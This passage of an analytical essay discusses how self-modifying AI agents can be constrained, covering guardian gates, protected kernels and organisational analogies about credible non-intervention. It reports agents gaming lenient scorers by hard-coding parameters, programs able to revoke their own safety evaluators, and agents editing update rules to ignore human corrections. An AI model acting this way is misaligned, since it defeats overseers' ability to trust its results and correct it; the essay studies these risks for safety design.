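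*Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent with a written constitution. The agent may rewrite its code, its prompts and the profile that describes its identity, provided that several AI models review the changes. The constitution forbids deleting or demoting principles 0 to 4, but this ban protects them only as long as the agent and its reviewers follow it. The constitution also gives the operator the final say over shutdown and rollback. Because the operator is outside the agent, they may be able to enforce this even if the agent stops following the constitution.

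In the design that Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Exo*, propose, software does the protecting. Their agent can edit its tools, its prompts, its use of memory and even its strategy for improving itself, all while it is working on a task. A protected layer underneath stores its credentials, keeps a history of what it has done and decides when new code takes effect. If π is the code now running, π′ the replacement that the agent has written and s the state of the system, then

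next code = π′ if G(s, π′) = 1, and π otherwise.

G is a check called the guardian, which runs separately from the code it judges. The agent can add to the history but cannot delete or overwrite anything in it. Krentsel and colleagues point out that these guarantees require the storage and replacement rules to stay outside the agent's editing authority. The guarantees also ensure very little about the agent's behaviour. The default guardian checks only that the new code can be built into a runnable program, so it would approve a version that overrode every subsystem.

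| What protects the part | What would let the centre change it |
|---|---|
| A rule that the agent follows | Ignoring the rule or deleting it |
| Software that refuses the edit | Rewriting that software or finding a fault in it |
| Hardware, or another party | Physical access, or the other party's help |

Software can belong in either of the last two rows, depending on whether the centre can write to it. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) studied an idealised kind of program that can recover its own complete source code, simulate itself for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and produce a modified version. They proved that such a program can rewrite any part of its working code through some sequence of modifications. This includes the evaluator that approves modifications, so the program can revoke any safety rule that the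 evaluator enforces. Unconditional protection needs something that the program cannot write to, such as separate software that runs it, hardware or an institution.

A self-modifying program's kernel is the core code that carries out its modifications. Zhang and colleagues showed that banning the program from rewriting the kernel while it is running does not keep the kernel fixed. The program can still reach any replacement kernel in at most three steps, and it remains a working program of the same kind throughout. A subsystem would therefore gain little from knowing that the centre cannot rewrite a running kernel.

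These results concern what a program could do to itself, not what it would choose to do. They also assume complete access to the source code, which Zhang and colleagues think today's language models lack. Even if a route exists, it may be too slow to use in time or have too high an undo cost to be worth taking.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that human and institutional oversight is currently the only boundary of the required kind. That seems too strong, because by their own account separate software or hardware would also work if the program could not write to it.

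### An agent made of ordinary parts

Hardware is not an absolute barrier either. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller, so nothing in the game can alter him, and he can treat himself as a single unchanging thing. Emmy acts in the real world, where she is inside the environment she is trying to influence and made of the same pieces as everything else in it. They argued that any real agent is like Emmy, although most theories of rational action describe agents like Alexei.

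Because Emmy is made of parts, she can modify herself, and whatever separates one part of her from another is an object in her environment. Demski and Garrabrant did not discuss promises to subsystems, but this point applies to them fairly directly. Suppose an agent keeps a subsystem on a memory chip that its own circuits cannot write to. If the agent controls a robot arm, it might be able to replace the chip, and if it can send messages, it might persuade a technician to do so. A designer can remove these routes only by limiting what the agent can do in the world or by guarding the chip against it.

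They also held that an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment. A centre that wants its restraint to last therefore has to guard against its later self much as it would against any other party with a reason to break into the subsystem.

Sealing off a subsystem does not remove the agent's reason to override it. Demski and Garrabrant considered an agent whose rewards come from a sealed box built into it, which might even punish tampering. They thought that an agent that understood its situation would still be motivated to take control of the box, because it wants the box to give high rewards. If the agent instead uses the box to evaluate its plans, the box also evaluates any plan to tamper with it, and gives that plan a poor score.

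A centre behind a boundary is like the agent that wants high rewards from the box. It still loses 4 on every bad proposal, so it would get around the boundary if it could do so easily. The aversion to overriding, discussed with the precommitment devices, would work more like the box that evaluates plans, because the centre would judge a plan to break through the boundary by a goal that counts against doing so. A boundary could also protect the aversion from accidental changes, and the aversion would give the centre less reason to test the boundary.

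### Which parts to hold fixed

If designers can protect only part of an agent, they have to decide which parts matter most. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) approaches this through the problem of trusting a successor. It describes a machine that may act only once it has proved that some condition holds. The machine builds an assistant that reasons by the same rules, and the assistant reports that it has found a proof. Because of Löb's theorem, the machine cannot conclude from this report that the condition holds. It has to check the proof line by line, although it already knows that it will find no mistake.

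Weaver dealt with this case by giving the machine a formal notion of an "assertible" statement, which is roughly one that has a perfect justification. The machine can show that whatever its system proves is assertible, and it may act on an assertible condition as if it had proved the condition.

Letting a successor act on its own is harder, because the machine must vouch in advance for every judgement the successor might make. One solution is to let the successor think but not act. Weaver suggested that for a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. He also constructed a chain of agents that do act, each able to justify switching on the next, but he admitted that the reasoning was nonstandard. It relies on numbers that fall by one from each agent to the next and never have definite values.

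The worked example already separates thinking from acting, since the subsystem works out proposals and the centre carries them out. Weaver's restriction would let the agent improve the code that works out proposals but not the code that acts. If that fixed code carried out every proposal and contained no override routine, the centre could not add one. But the agent could still rewrite the subsystem, so the subsystem would need its own protection.

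Another reason for fixing some parts is to protect the agent's ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) divides what a learner might change about itself into five categories: its rules for updating, the range of hypotheses it can represent, its architecture, the computing machinery and memory it runs on, and the procedure that selects and approves its edits. An edit can improve the learner's results on the data it has while damaging its ability to learn from more data, which the paper calls the utility-learning tension.

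In one example, a learner sorts points on a line into two classes by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each point, and raises the polynomial's degree by one whenever this improves its score. A polynomial of degree 9 can reproduce any labelling of ten points, even a random one, so a perfect score on ten points would be no evidence that the learner could classify an eleventh correctly. The usual measure of capacity for a family of classifiers is the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way, which is d + 1 for polynomials of degree d.

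One standard guarantee of learning theory is that, with enough independent examples from any fixed source, a learner will probably get close to the best hypothesis available to it. Wang and colleagues proved that this guarantee holds under self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of everything the learner could turn itself into. They proposed accepting an edit only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data.

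It is not enough to cap each version of the learner separately. A family containing a single hypothesis has a capacity of zero, but a learner that could switch to any such family could fit any data at all. The cap also has to be out of the learner's reach, or the learner could raise it whenever a higher degree improved its score. (Wang and colleagues didn't put it this way, but it follows from how their learner chooses its edits.)

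Wang, Dorchen and Jin later applied the argument to human correction in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026). Suppose an agent learns both from its score on a task and from people's corrections, and it edits its update rule to give corrections less and less weight. It may do its task as well as before and pass the same tests, but further corrections will hardly change it. Wang and colleagues therefore wanted limits on edits to what an agent can represent, how it updates and how it approves further edits. They also proposed reserving some of an agent's capacity for future corrections, so that ordinary optimisation could not use it up.

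The idea that agents will tend to make themselves harder to correct is still a hypothesis, supported by theoretical argument and a small synthetic study. The argument is a good reason to protect the mechanisms for correction and approval. It is a much weaker reason to freeze a subsystem, because nobody could correct a frozen subsystem either.

### A working design

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent, built in October 2026, that is divided into parts it can edit and parts it cannot. The agent looks for better solutions to problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding smaller quantum circuits. It can edit its own prompts, tools, skills and notes on past experience, and the procedure it uses to propose edits. Ganesan calls these parts the genome, and they include everything the agent could have a legitimate reason to change. The agent cannot write to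 the kernel, which contains the scoring programs, the archive of earlier versions, the spending limits and the gate that approves edits, so it cannot alter its own scores.

The agents work in sandboxes, isolated environments that do not contain the kernel's code, the hidden test data or the scorers. An agent that proposes an edit has to explain the evidence for it and predict what it will fix. The kernel then checks that

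- the edit changes only files in the genome, and no more than 12 of them
- performance does not fall by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks, one of them held out for testing
- the new version costs at most 1.5 times as much to run as the old one.

If the score rises by more than 0.3, the edit waits for human review, presumably because such a large gain may mean something has gone wrong.

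Only one edit the system derived from its own experience reached this gate. It added four pieces of advice to the notes. The score on the first set of tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the score on the held-out set stayed at 1.000, but the new version cost 2.02 times as much, so the kernel rejected it. The gate worked as intended, but one case is very little evidence of how well it would stop a harmful edit.

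There is better evidence that an edit needs testing on more than the problem it was meant to solve. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an outside gate tested rules that agents wrote for themselves. Of the 383 rules it rejected, 211 had fixed their target but degraded protected behaviour that used to work. The gate replayed at most two protected cases in each round, so it could easily have missed other damage.

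The scorers were the weak point of the Infinity Machine. Agents exploited lenient ones four times, usually within a single round of the search. One task was to build the smallest neural network that could add two ten-digit numbers. An agent appeared to reduce it to one parameter by writing four of the others into the program as constants, which the scorer did not count. Two of the verifiers, the programs that check solutions, remained exploitable for a full round before the operator fixed them.

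One fault in a later run involved no exploit. The system wrote its own task, to find a network that sorts 31 inputs with fewer comparisons than the record of 180, but it set up the scoring backwards, so networks with more comparisons scored higher. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0 and the record network scored 0.455, while an improvement to 179 would have scored 0.364. None of the automatic checks detected the error.

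The boundary kept the agents from changing their scorers, even to fix a scorer that was wrong. Several agents did report mistakes in the operator's set-up. Ganesan saw no attempt to escape a sandbox or read the hidden data, but did not search the records systematically for one.

A kernel like this could also contain the code that carries out a subsystem's proposals, so the centre could not add an override. The subsystem would then have to trust the operator, who can change the kernel and did so by hand several times. If the operator wanted the same things as the centre and could intervene in time, the subsystem would be no better off than with a keyholder who releases the override routine for every bad proposal.

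### What a boundary costs

A boundary that nobody can open rules out selective intervention, because it blocks even the interventions that would bring a net gain. Real systems have a similar problem. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested ways for an operating system to protect an agent's own files, and the barriers that blocked every tested kind of change also blocked approved updates.

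In the original worked example, a full boundary is worth 4.0 to the centre, because a bad proposal does only 4 units of harm. Now move 5 points of probability from good proposals to disastrous ones that would cost the centre 60 each. Proposals are then good with probability 0.75, bad in the ordinary way with probability 0.2 and disastrous with probability 0.05. A centre that has to carry them all out averages

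0.75 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 − 0.05 × 60 = 0.7.

The 5% of proposals that are disastrous remove most of the boundary's value. If slightly more than 6% were disastrous, the centre would do better with no boundary and no proposals.

An exception for only the disastrous proposals recovers most of the loss. The centre then averages 0.75 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 3.7. The subsystem's expected payoff is 0.95 × 4 − 3.5 = +0.3, so it still makes proposals. This works only if the exception stays narrow.

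| What the centre can override | Share of all proposals overridden | Subsystem's expected result | Centre's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | +0.5 | 0.7 |
| Disastrous proposals only | 5% | +0.3 | 3.7 |
| Disastrous proposals and 37.5% of ordinary bad ones | 12.5% | 0 | 4.0 |
| Disastrous proposals and half of ordinary bad ones | 15% | −0.1 | 0 (no proposal) |
| Every bad or disastrous proposal | 25% | −0.5 | 0 (no proposal) |

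As before, the third row assumes that the subsystem makes a proposal when it only breaks even. The centre does worse in the last two rows than it would with a boundary that had no exception, so a designer who expected the exception to widen over time might prefer to leave it out and accept an occasional disaster.

The centre cannot be trusted to decide which proposals are disastrous. It gains 4 whenever an ordinary bad proposal passes for a disastrous one, so it would stretch the exception to cover every bad proposal. The subsystem has the opposite incentive, because it gains 4 if a disastrous proposal passes for an ordinary one. The test would therefore have to be out of reach of both, and both would have a reason to look for faults in it, as the agents in the Infinity Machine did with their scorers.

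Accidental errors in the test matter too, and wrongly blocking proposals can be worse for the centre than missing disastrous ones. If the test missed half of the disastrous proposals, the centre's average would fall from 3.7 to 2.2. If it caught all of them but also blocked one in ten of the harmless or mildly harmful proposals, the share overridden would rise to 14.5%, the subsystem would stop making proposals, and the centre would get 0. With these numbers, the test can block at most about 8% of the harmless or mildly harmful proposals.

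A full boundary also prevents the centre from repairing the subsystem. If a fault in the subsystem raised the share of ordinary bad proposals to 70% and none were disastrous, the centre would lose 1.0 per round, like the updateless centre with the mistaken prior. Unlike that centre, it could know exactly what was wrong, but the losses would continue unless someone outside the agent could stop them.

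A smaller boundary might avoid much of this. The agent's designers could protect only the record of what the centre does to the subsystem, rather than the subsystem itself. Exo's history, which the agent can add to but not erase, is close to the log of overrides that seemed necessary for repeated dealings. The centre could still intervene and make repairs, but it could not hide an override afterwards. Suppose the centre promises to override only disastrous proposals, and the subsystem would stop working for good if the centre broke this promise. The centre gains 4 by overriding an ordinary bad proposal and loses 3.7 in every later round, so it keeps the promise if its discount factor γ is at least about 0.52. If it had promised never to override anything, it would gain 60 by breaking the promise and lose only 0.7 in each later round, so γ would have to be at least about 0.99.

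For this to work, the subsystem must be able to read the record directly and tell from it whether an overridden proposal really was disastrous. In Exo, the agent can edit the code that selects which parts of the history reach the language model, so a centre with that power could leave the record intact but keep the subsystem from seeing it.

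## What happens in organisations that promise not to overrule?

The argument for restraint has so far relied on models in which subordinates do less if they expect their superiors to overrule them. Case studies, surveys and laboratory experiments give some idea of whether people behave like this. All of this evidence is about people, so applying it to a centre and its subsystems is an inference.

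### The spaghetti organisation

*Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids*, a case study by Nicolai Foss, examines Oticon, a Danish manufacturer of hearing aids. Oticon led the world market in 1979 with a 15% share, which had fallen to 7% by the end of 1987. Lars Kolind became chief executive in 1988 and at first controlled almost everything himself, approving even trivial expenses. Once he had cut costs as far as he could, he tried giving up that control. In August 1991 he moved the headquarters to a new building without private offices and replaced its departments with a shifting collection of projects, which he called the "spaghetti organisation".

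Any employee could propose a project, advertise for colleagues on an electronic bulletin board and join as many other projects as they liked. Project leaders ran their projects as they saw fit and negotiated their colleagues' pay. Insiders compared the arrangement to a free market.

However, a committee of Kolind and three other managers had to approve each project. It formally required only that a project fit Oticon's business and earn a positive return over three years at a discount rate of 30%. The committee then reviewed each project every three months, and often halted projects it had approved or changed who worked on them. Sometimes new technology had made a project unnecessary or the original idea had turned out to be poor. The committee considered these interventions unavoidable, because any written plan would soon have been out of date.

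A centre would have much the same reasons for overriding a bad proposal, but at Oticon the interventions badly damaged motivation. Employees came to see them as arbitrary, and in 1995 they confronted their managers at a meeting announced as "Take shots at top management!". They complained that the firm was much better at starting projects than at finishing them. From 1996 Oticon returned to a more conventional structure. Managers came up with most of the projects, appointed the leaders, and explicitly committed to seeing approved projects through.

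Employees could believe in this policy partly because managers now examined ideas more carefully before approving them, and so had less reason to change their minds later. Suppose the subsystem in the worked example first submits an outline, which uses almost no resources, and the centre recognises and rejects half of the bad proposals at that stage. Eight in nine of the remaining outlines will then lead to good proposals. Even if the centre later overrides every bad proposal it missed, the subsystem can expect 4 × 8/9 − 3.5 = +0.06 from working out an approved outline, so it goes ahead. The centre averages 4.8 per outline without promising anything. It needs to recognise only about 43% of the bad proposals for the subsystem to go ahead. But an early check can't catch a proposal that turns bad because of later news, as some of Oticon's projects did.

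It is harder to tell whether the interventions hurt Oticon's results. Revenue rose from 477 million kroner in 1991 to 940 million in 1995 and 1,884 million in 1999, so it roughly doubled in the four years before the retreat and again in the four years after. The profit margin rose from 1.8% in 1991 to 17.9% in 1994, fell to 12.4% in 1995 and returned to 17.9% by 1999. The spaghetti organisation also halved product development time, but many of its new products built on projects that the old organisation had shelved, some begun as early as 1979, and the firm could make that gain only once.

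Other problems may have contributed to the retreat. Nobody tracked how much time employees had committed to their projects. About 70 projects were running at any time, and the firm kept records of only the 10 to 20 largest. Project leaders lured staff away from one another, and some teams kept knowledge to themselves because they were competing for resources. Kolind, whose leadership may have held the organisation together, was increasingly busy with subsidiaries. Foss thought that limiting the number of projects per person would have solved much of the scheduling problem, and considered intervention the most likely decisive cause.

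That conclusion seems plausible but far from certain. Few of the 1991 employees were still at the firm, so Foss relied mainly on other people's accounts and on interviews in 2000 with Kolind and the head of human resources. The retreat also began after Oticon had introduced its major innovations, so the firm may have done well to try a chaotic structure for five years and then abandon it.

Kolind and the committee never promised to leave projects alone, and apparently saw no reason to. Employees inferred their freedom from the talk about autonomy and markets. We can therefore learn more from Oticon about subordinates who expect freedom and don't get it than about whether an explicit promise would have held. The subsystem in the worked example would never be disappointed in this way, because it expects the overrides from the start.

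### Making intervention costlier or less tempting

Foss suggested several ways for managers to commit themselves not to intervene. They could choose not to learn a project's details, which is easier in a hierarchy with many layers. They could also announce a policy of non-intervention so publicly that breaking it would embarrass them, or invest their own money in the firm.

Kolind had invested 25 million kroner, about $4 million, and the committee intervened anyway. The worked example suggests that this happened because the centre's stake in the result is what makes it want to override bad proposals. Doubling that stake would double its gain from each override as well as its gain from restraint. A financial stake helps only if a manager would otherwise intervene for some reason other than the firm's profits.

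In *Hands Off!*, Foss and Foss (2005) define delegation as credible when managers have no good reason to overrule employees or to reduce their discretion, and everybody knows this. Managers can reduce discretion without reversing any decisions, for example by tightening a budget or supervising more closely. Similarly, the centre can rewrite a subsystem instead of overruling it.

Managers may have reasons that seem sensible for breaking a promise not to overrule employees. In one of Foss and Foss's examples, a firm gives its employees more freedom in order to get new ideas. The employees produce so many that the firm is fully occupied carrying them out, so managers take back some of the freedom. By then the employees may feel entitled to it, and they cannot easily tell whether the managers had the firm's interests in mind.

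Foss and Foss argued that managers are less likely to intervene if an organisation's structure, rewards and methods of coordination fit together. When tasks depend heavily on one another, employees with a lot of freedom may launch competing products or overuse a shared resource, which gives managers a reason to intervene. An agent's designers could apply this by reducing conflicts between subsystems. If this halved the share of bad proposals in the worked example, the subsystem's expected payoff would be 0.9 × 4 − 3.5 = +0.1 even if the centre overrode every bad proposal, so the centre would no longer need a promise.

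Foss, Foss and Vázquez (2006), in *'Tying the manager's hands'*, used data on 329 Spanish firms in the food and electrical or electronics industries to study constraints on managers. They suggested that managers intervene less opportunistically if they have staked their personal reputation, if employees control important assets or if trade unions are strong. A subsystem might have some similar protections in repeated dealings, because it may be hard to replace or able to stop work together with others.

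They tested four hypotheses with path analysis, a statistical method that estimates the strength of each link in a proposed chain of causes. The method largely assumes the direction of the links, so a strong link between motivation and restraint, for instance, might mean that managers see less need to interfere with motivated employees.

Foss and colleagues were also studying a somewhat different problem, in which managers intervene for private benefit at the firm's expense. The centre in the worked example has no private benefit to pursue, so a constraint that works on a self-serving manager may not work on it. For example, if the centre had staked its reputation on acting for the good of the whole agent, it could override every bad proposal and keep that reputation.

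Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, discussed a news report that Google would let certain units run like independent start-ups, with almost no approvals from headquarters. Insiders were sceptical because, according to the reporter, big companies need certain processes to run, and these almost always spread to the businesses they buy. A parent company could break its promise this way without anyone deciding to.

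### Keeping control at a loss

Experiments make it easier to separate causes. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model of authority into a two-player computer game, played mostly by students in Zurich. In each round, a principal and an agent saw 36 cards. One lay face up and paid each player 10 points. The other 35 lay face down. One of these was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's favourite, and 33 paid nothing.

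The principal began each round with the right to choose the card, and could transfer that right to the agent for free but could not take it back. Each player then chose an effort between 0 and 100, which was their percentage chance of learning what was on all the cards. An effort of 50 cost 6.25 points and an effort of 100 cost 25. The player without the right to choose could recommend a card. Players were randomly matched with a new partner for each of the ten rounds.

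A player scored 40 points for their own favourite card and either 20 or 35 for the other player's favourite, depending on the version of the game. The predictions in the table assume that both players maximise their average score and correctly anticipate each other.

| Payoff from the other's favourite (principal / agent) | Better choice for the principal | How often principals delegated | Agent's effort as subordinate (predicted) | Agent's effort when in charge (predicted) |
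|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 35 | Keep control | 16.3% | 22.8 (25) | 68.1 (45) |
| 20 / 20 | Keep control | 13.9% | 14.3 (25) | 68.3 (55) |
| 35 / 35 | Delegate | 35.5% | 26.5 (35) | 58.7 (45) |
| 35 / 20 | Delegate | 42.7% | 17.3 (35) | 65.1 (55) |

In the last two versions, principals should always have delegated, but they usually kept control. In the last version, those who kept control averaged 18.4 points per round, compared with 26.6 for those who delegated. Even judging by the effort they said they expected from their agents, principals would have done better to delegate in 92% of the cases where they kept control, provided they then chose their own effort well. More practice helped only somewhat. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for delegating, principals delegated 56.5% of the time in the second half.

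Principals seem to have disliked being overruled. A principal who had delegated could still search for the cards, find the best one and then watch the agent choose a different one. Principals who had just been overruled in this way were less likely to delegate again than principals who had found nothing, although both had received the same payoff from the agent's card. Fehr and colleagues also ran a version in which the player without the right to choose could neither search nor make recommendations, so nobody could be overruled. Principals delegated 67.1% of the time in this version, compared with 41.3% in one that allowed overruling, even though delegation paid better when overruling was possible.

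The proposed explanation is regret. A principal who gives up the right to choose and then finds the best card knows they would have earned more by keeping that right. In support of this, principals who turned down more gambles in a separate task were less likely to delegate.

This result counts against the idea that a good enough precommitment device will solve the problem. The principals had a perfectly reliable device that was free to use, and they usually didn't use it. But the centre in the worked example would accept such a device, because it cares only about its average result.

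The agents' effort fits the theory better. They searched harder when they were in charge, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, but their effort was 32 to 54 points higher, rather than the predicted 10 to 30. Part of the reason is that subordinates made no effort at all in 28% to 54% of cases, depending on the version and on which player was the subordinate. Making no effort was almost always a mistake, because an effort of 5 cost only 0.06 points and would have been worthwhile unless the other player was practically certain to learn the cards.

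Subordinates also responded only weakly to changes in the risk of being overruled. Players in charge who knew the cards nearly always chose their own favourite, so their effort was roughly the probability that they would overrule a good recommendation. A subordinate who expected this probability to be ten percentage points higher should have reduced effort by six points. On average, agents reduced theirs by 1.6 points, and principals who had become subordinates reduced theirs by 3.8.

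People in the position of the subsystem in the worked example would therefore probably stop making proposals at different override rates. Some would give up as soon as they could be overruled, and others would carry on at a loss. A centre with many such subsystems would lose proposals gradually as it intervened more, rather than all at once when it overrode more than 62.5% of the bad ones.

The game also leaves out promises. A principal could keep the right to choose or permanently give it up, but could not keep it and promise not to use it. We can therefore use the results to compare full control with a full transfer of control, but not to learn how subordinates would respond to a promise that might be broken.

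### Control that people resent

People may also react badly to control that takes nothing away from them. In an experiment that the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld reported in 2006, an agent decided how much to transfer to a principal, who could first impose a minimum. A minimum prevents selfish agents from transferring nothing, but some agents who would have transferred more than the minimum may respond by giving less. Falk and Kosfeld found that this hidden cost of control could outweigh the benefit.

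Later experimenters reproduced the effect in the laboratory, but it may be less important outside it. In *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, Landry, Lange and colleagues report a field experiment with nearly 3,000 households that found little evidence of hidden costs of this general kind.

A minimum is also quite different from an override because the agent knows about it before starting, so it never makes finished work useless. If people give less in response, it is probably because they take the minimum as a sign of distrust and feel less generous.

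### What might apply to an agent's parts

Resentment of this kind is probably the finding least likely to carry over to an agent. A subsystem built to increase some quantity has no reason to punish the centre for a limit that doesn't affect that quantity. It also need not have a career or feel entitled to its freedom. Oticon's employees had both a material interest in their projects and feelings about how the firm treated them, and the case study cannot separate the effects of the two. It may therefore exaggerate how much harm overrides would do inside an agent.

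A subsystem does not need feelings to make less effort when it expects overrides, though. The Zurich players changed partners every round, so career concerns cannot explain why agents worked harder when they were in charge. The model predicted some of this difference from the payoffs alone. A subsystem that pursues its own payoff and can anticipate the centre's decisions would probably show the predicted part, but the rest may be specific to people.

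The reluctance to give up control is harder to judge, because a centre that had learned from human decisions might share it. Suppose it gave regret about avoidable losses as much weight as the losses themselves. It would then gain 8 instead of 4 by overriding a bad proposal, so a device with an undo cost of 5 would no longer restrain it. The agent's designers and operators might be reluctant too. They would have to approve any boundary that they could not reopen, and the experiment suggests that some would refuse even if the boundary was clearly worthwhile.

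Subsystems built on language models complicate this, because they learn from human writing and might imitate human resentment. Only observing such agents could show whether they do. Observers would have to measure how many proposals a subsystem makes and how much effort it puts into them, because a model can describe resentment without acting on it.

The worked example suggests two tests. If making a proposal used up 3 instead of 3.5, proposing would be worthwhile for the subsystem even if the centre overrode every bad proposal. A subsystem that responded only to its payoff would keep making proposals, while one averse to overrides themselves might stop. To find out whether a subsystem anticipates the centre, researchers could restore the original 3.5 and show the subsystem the centre's rule before any overrides. If it stopped making proposals immediately, it would be predicting the centre's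 behaviour. If it stopped only after a number of overrides, it would be learning from its rewards, and if it never stopped, the centre could override it freely. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with different wording and the same payoffs, in case the subsystem was just reacting to a word like "overrule".

They could test the centre much as Fehr and colleagues tested their principals. Before each round, they would offer it a free and irreversible way to give up overrides for that round, and check that it understood this would raise its average from 0 to 4.0. A centre that often refused would be valuing control for its own sake.
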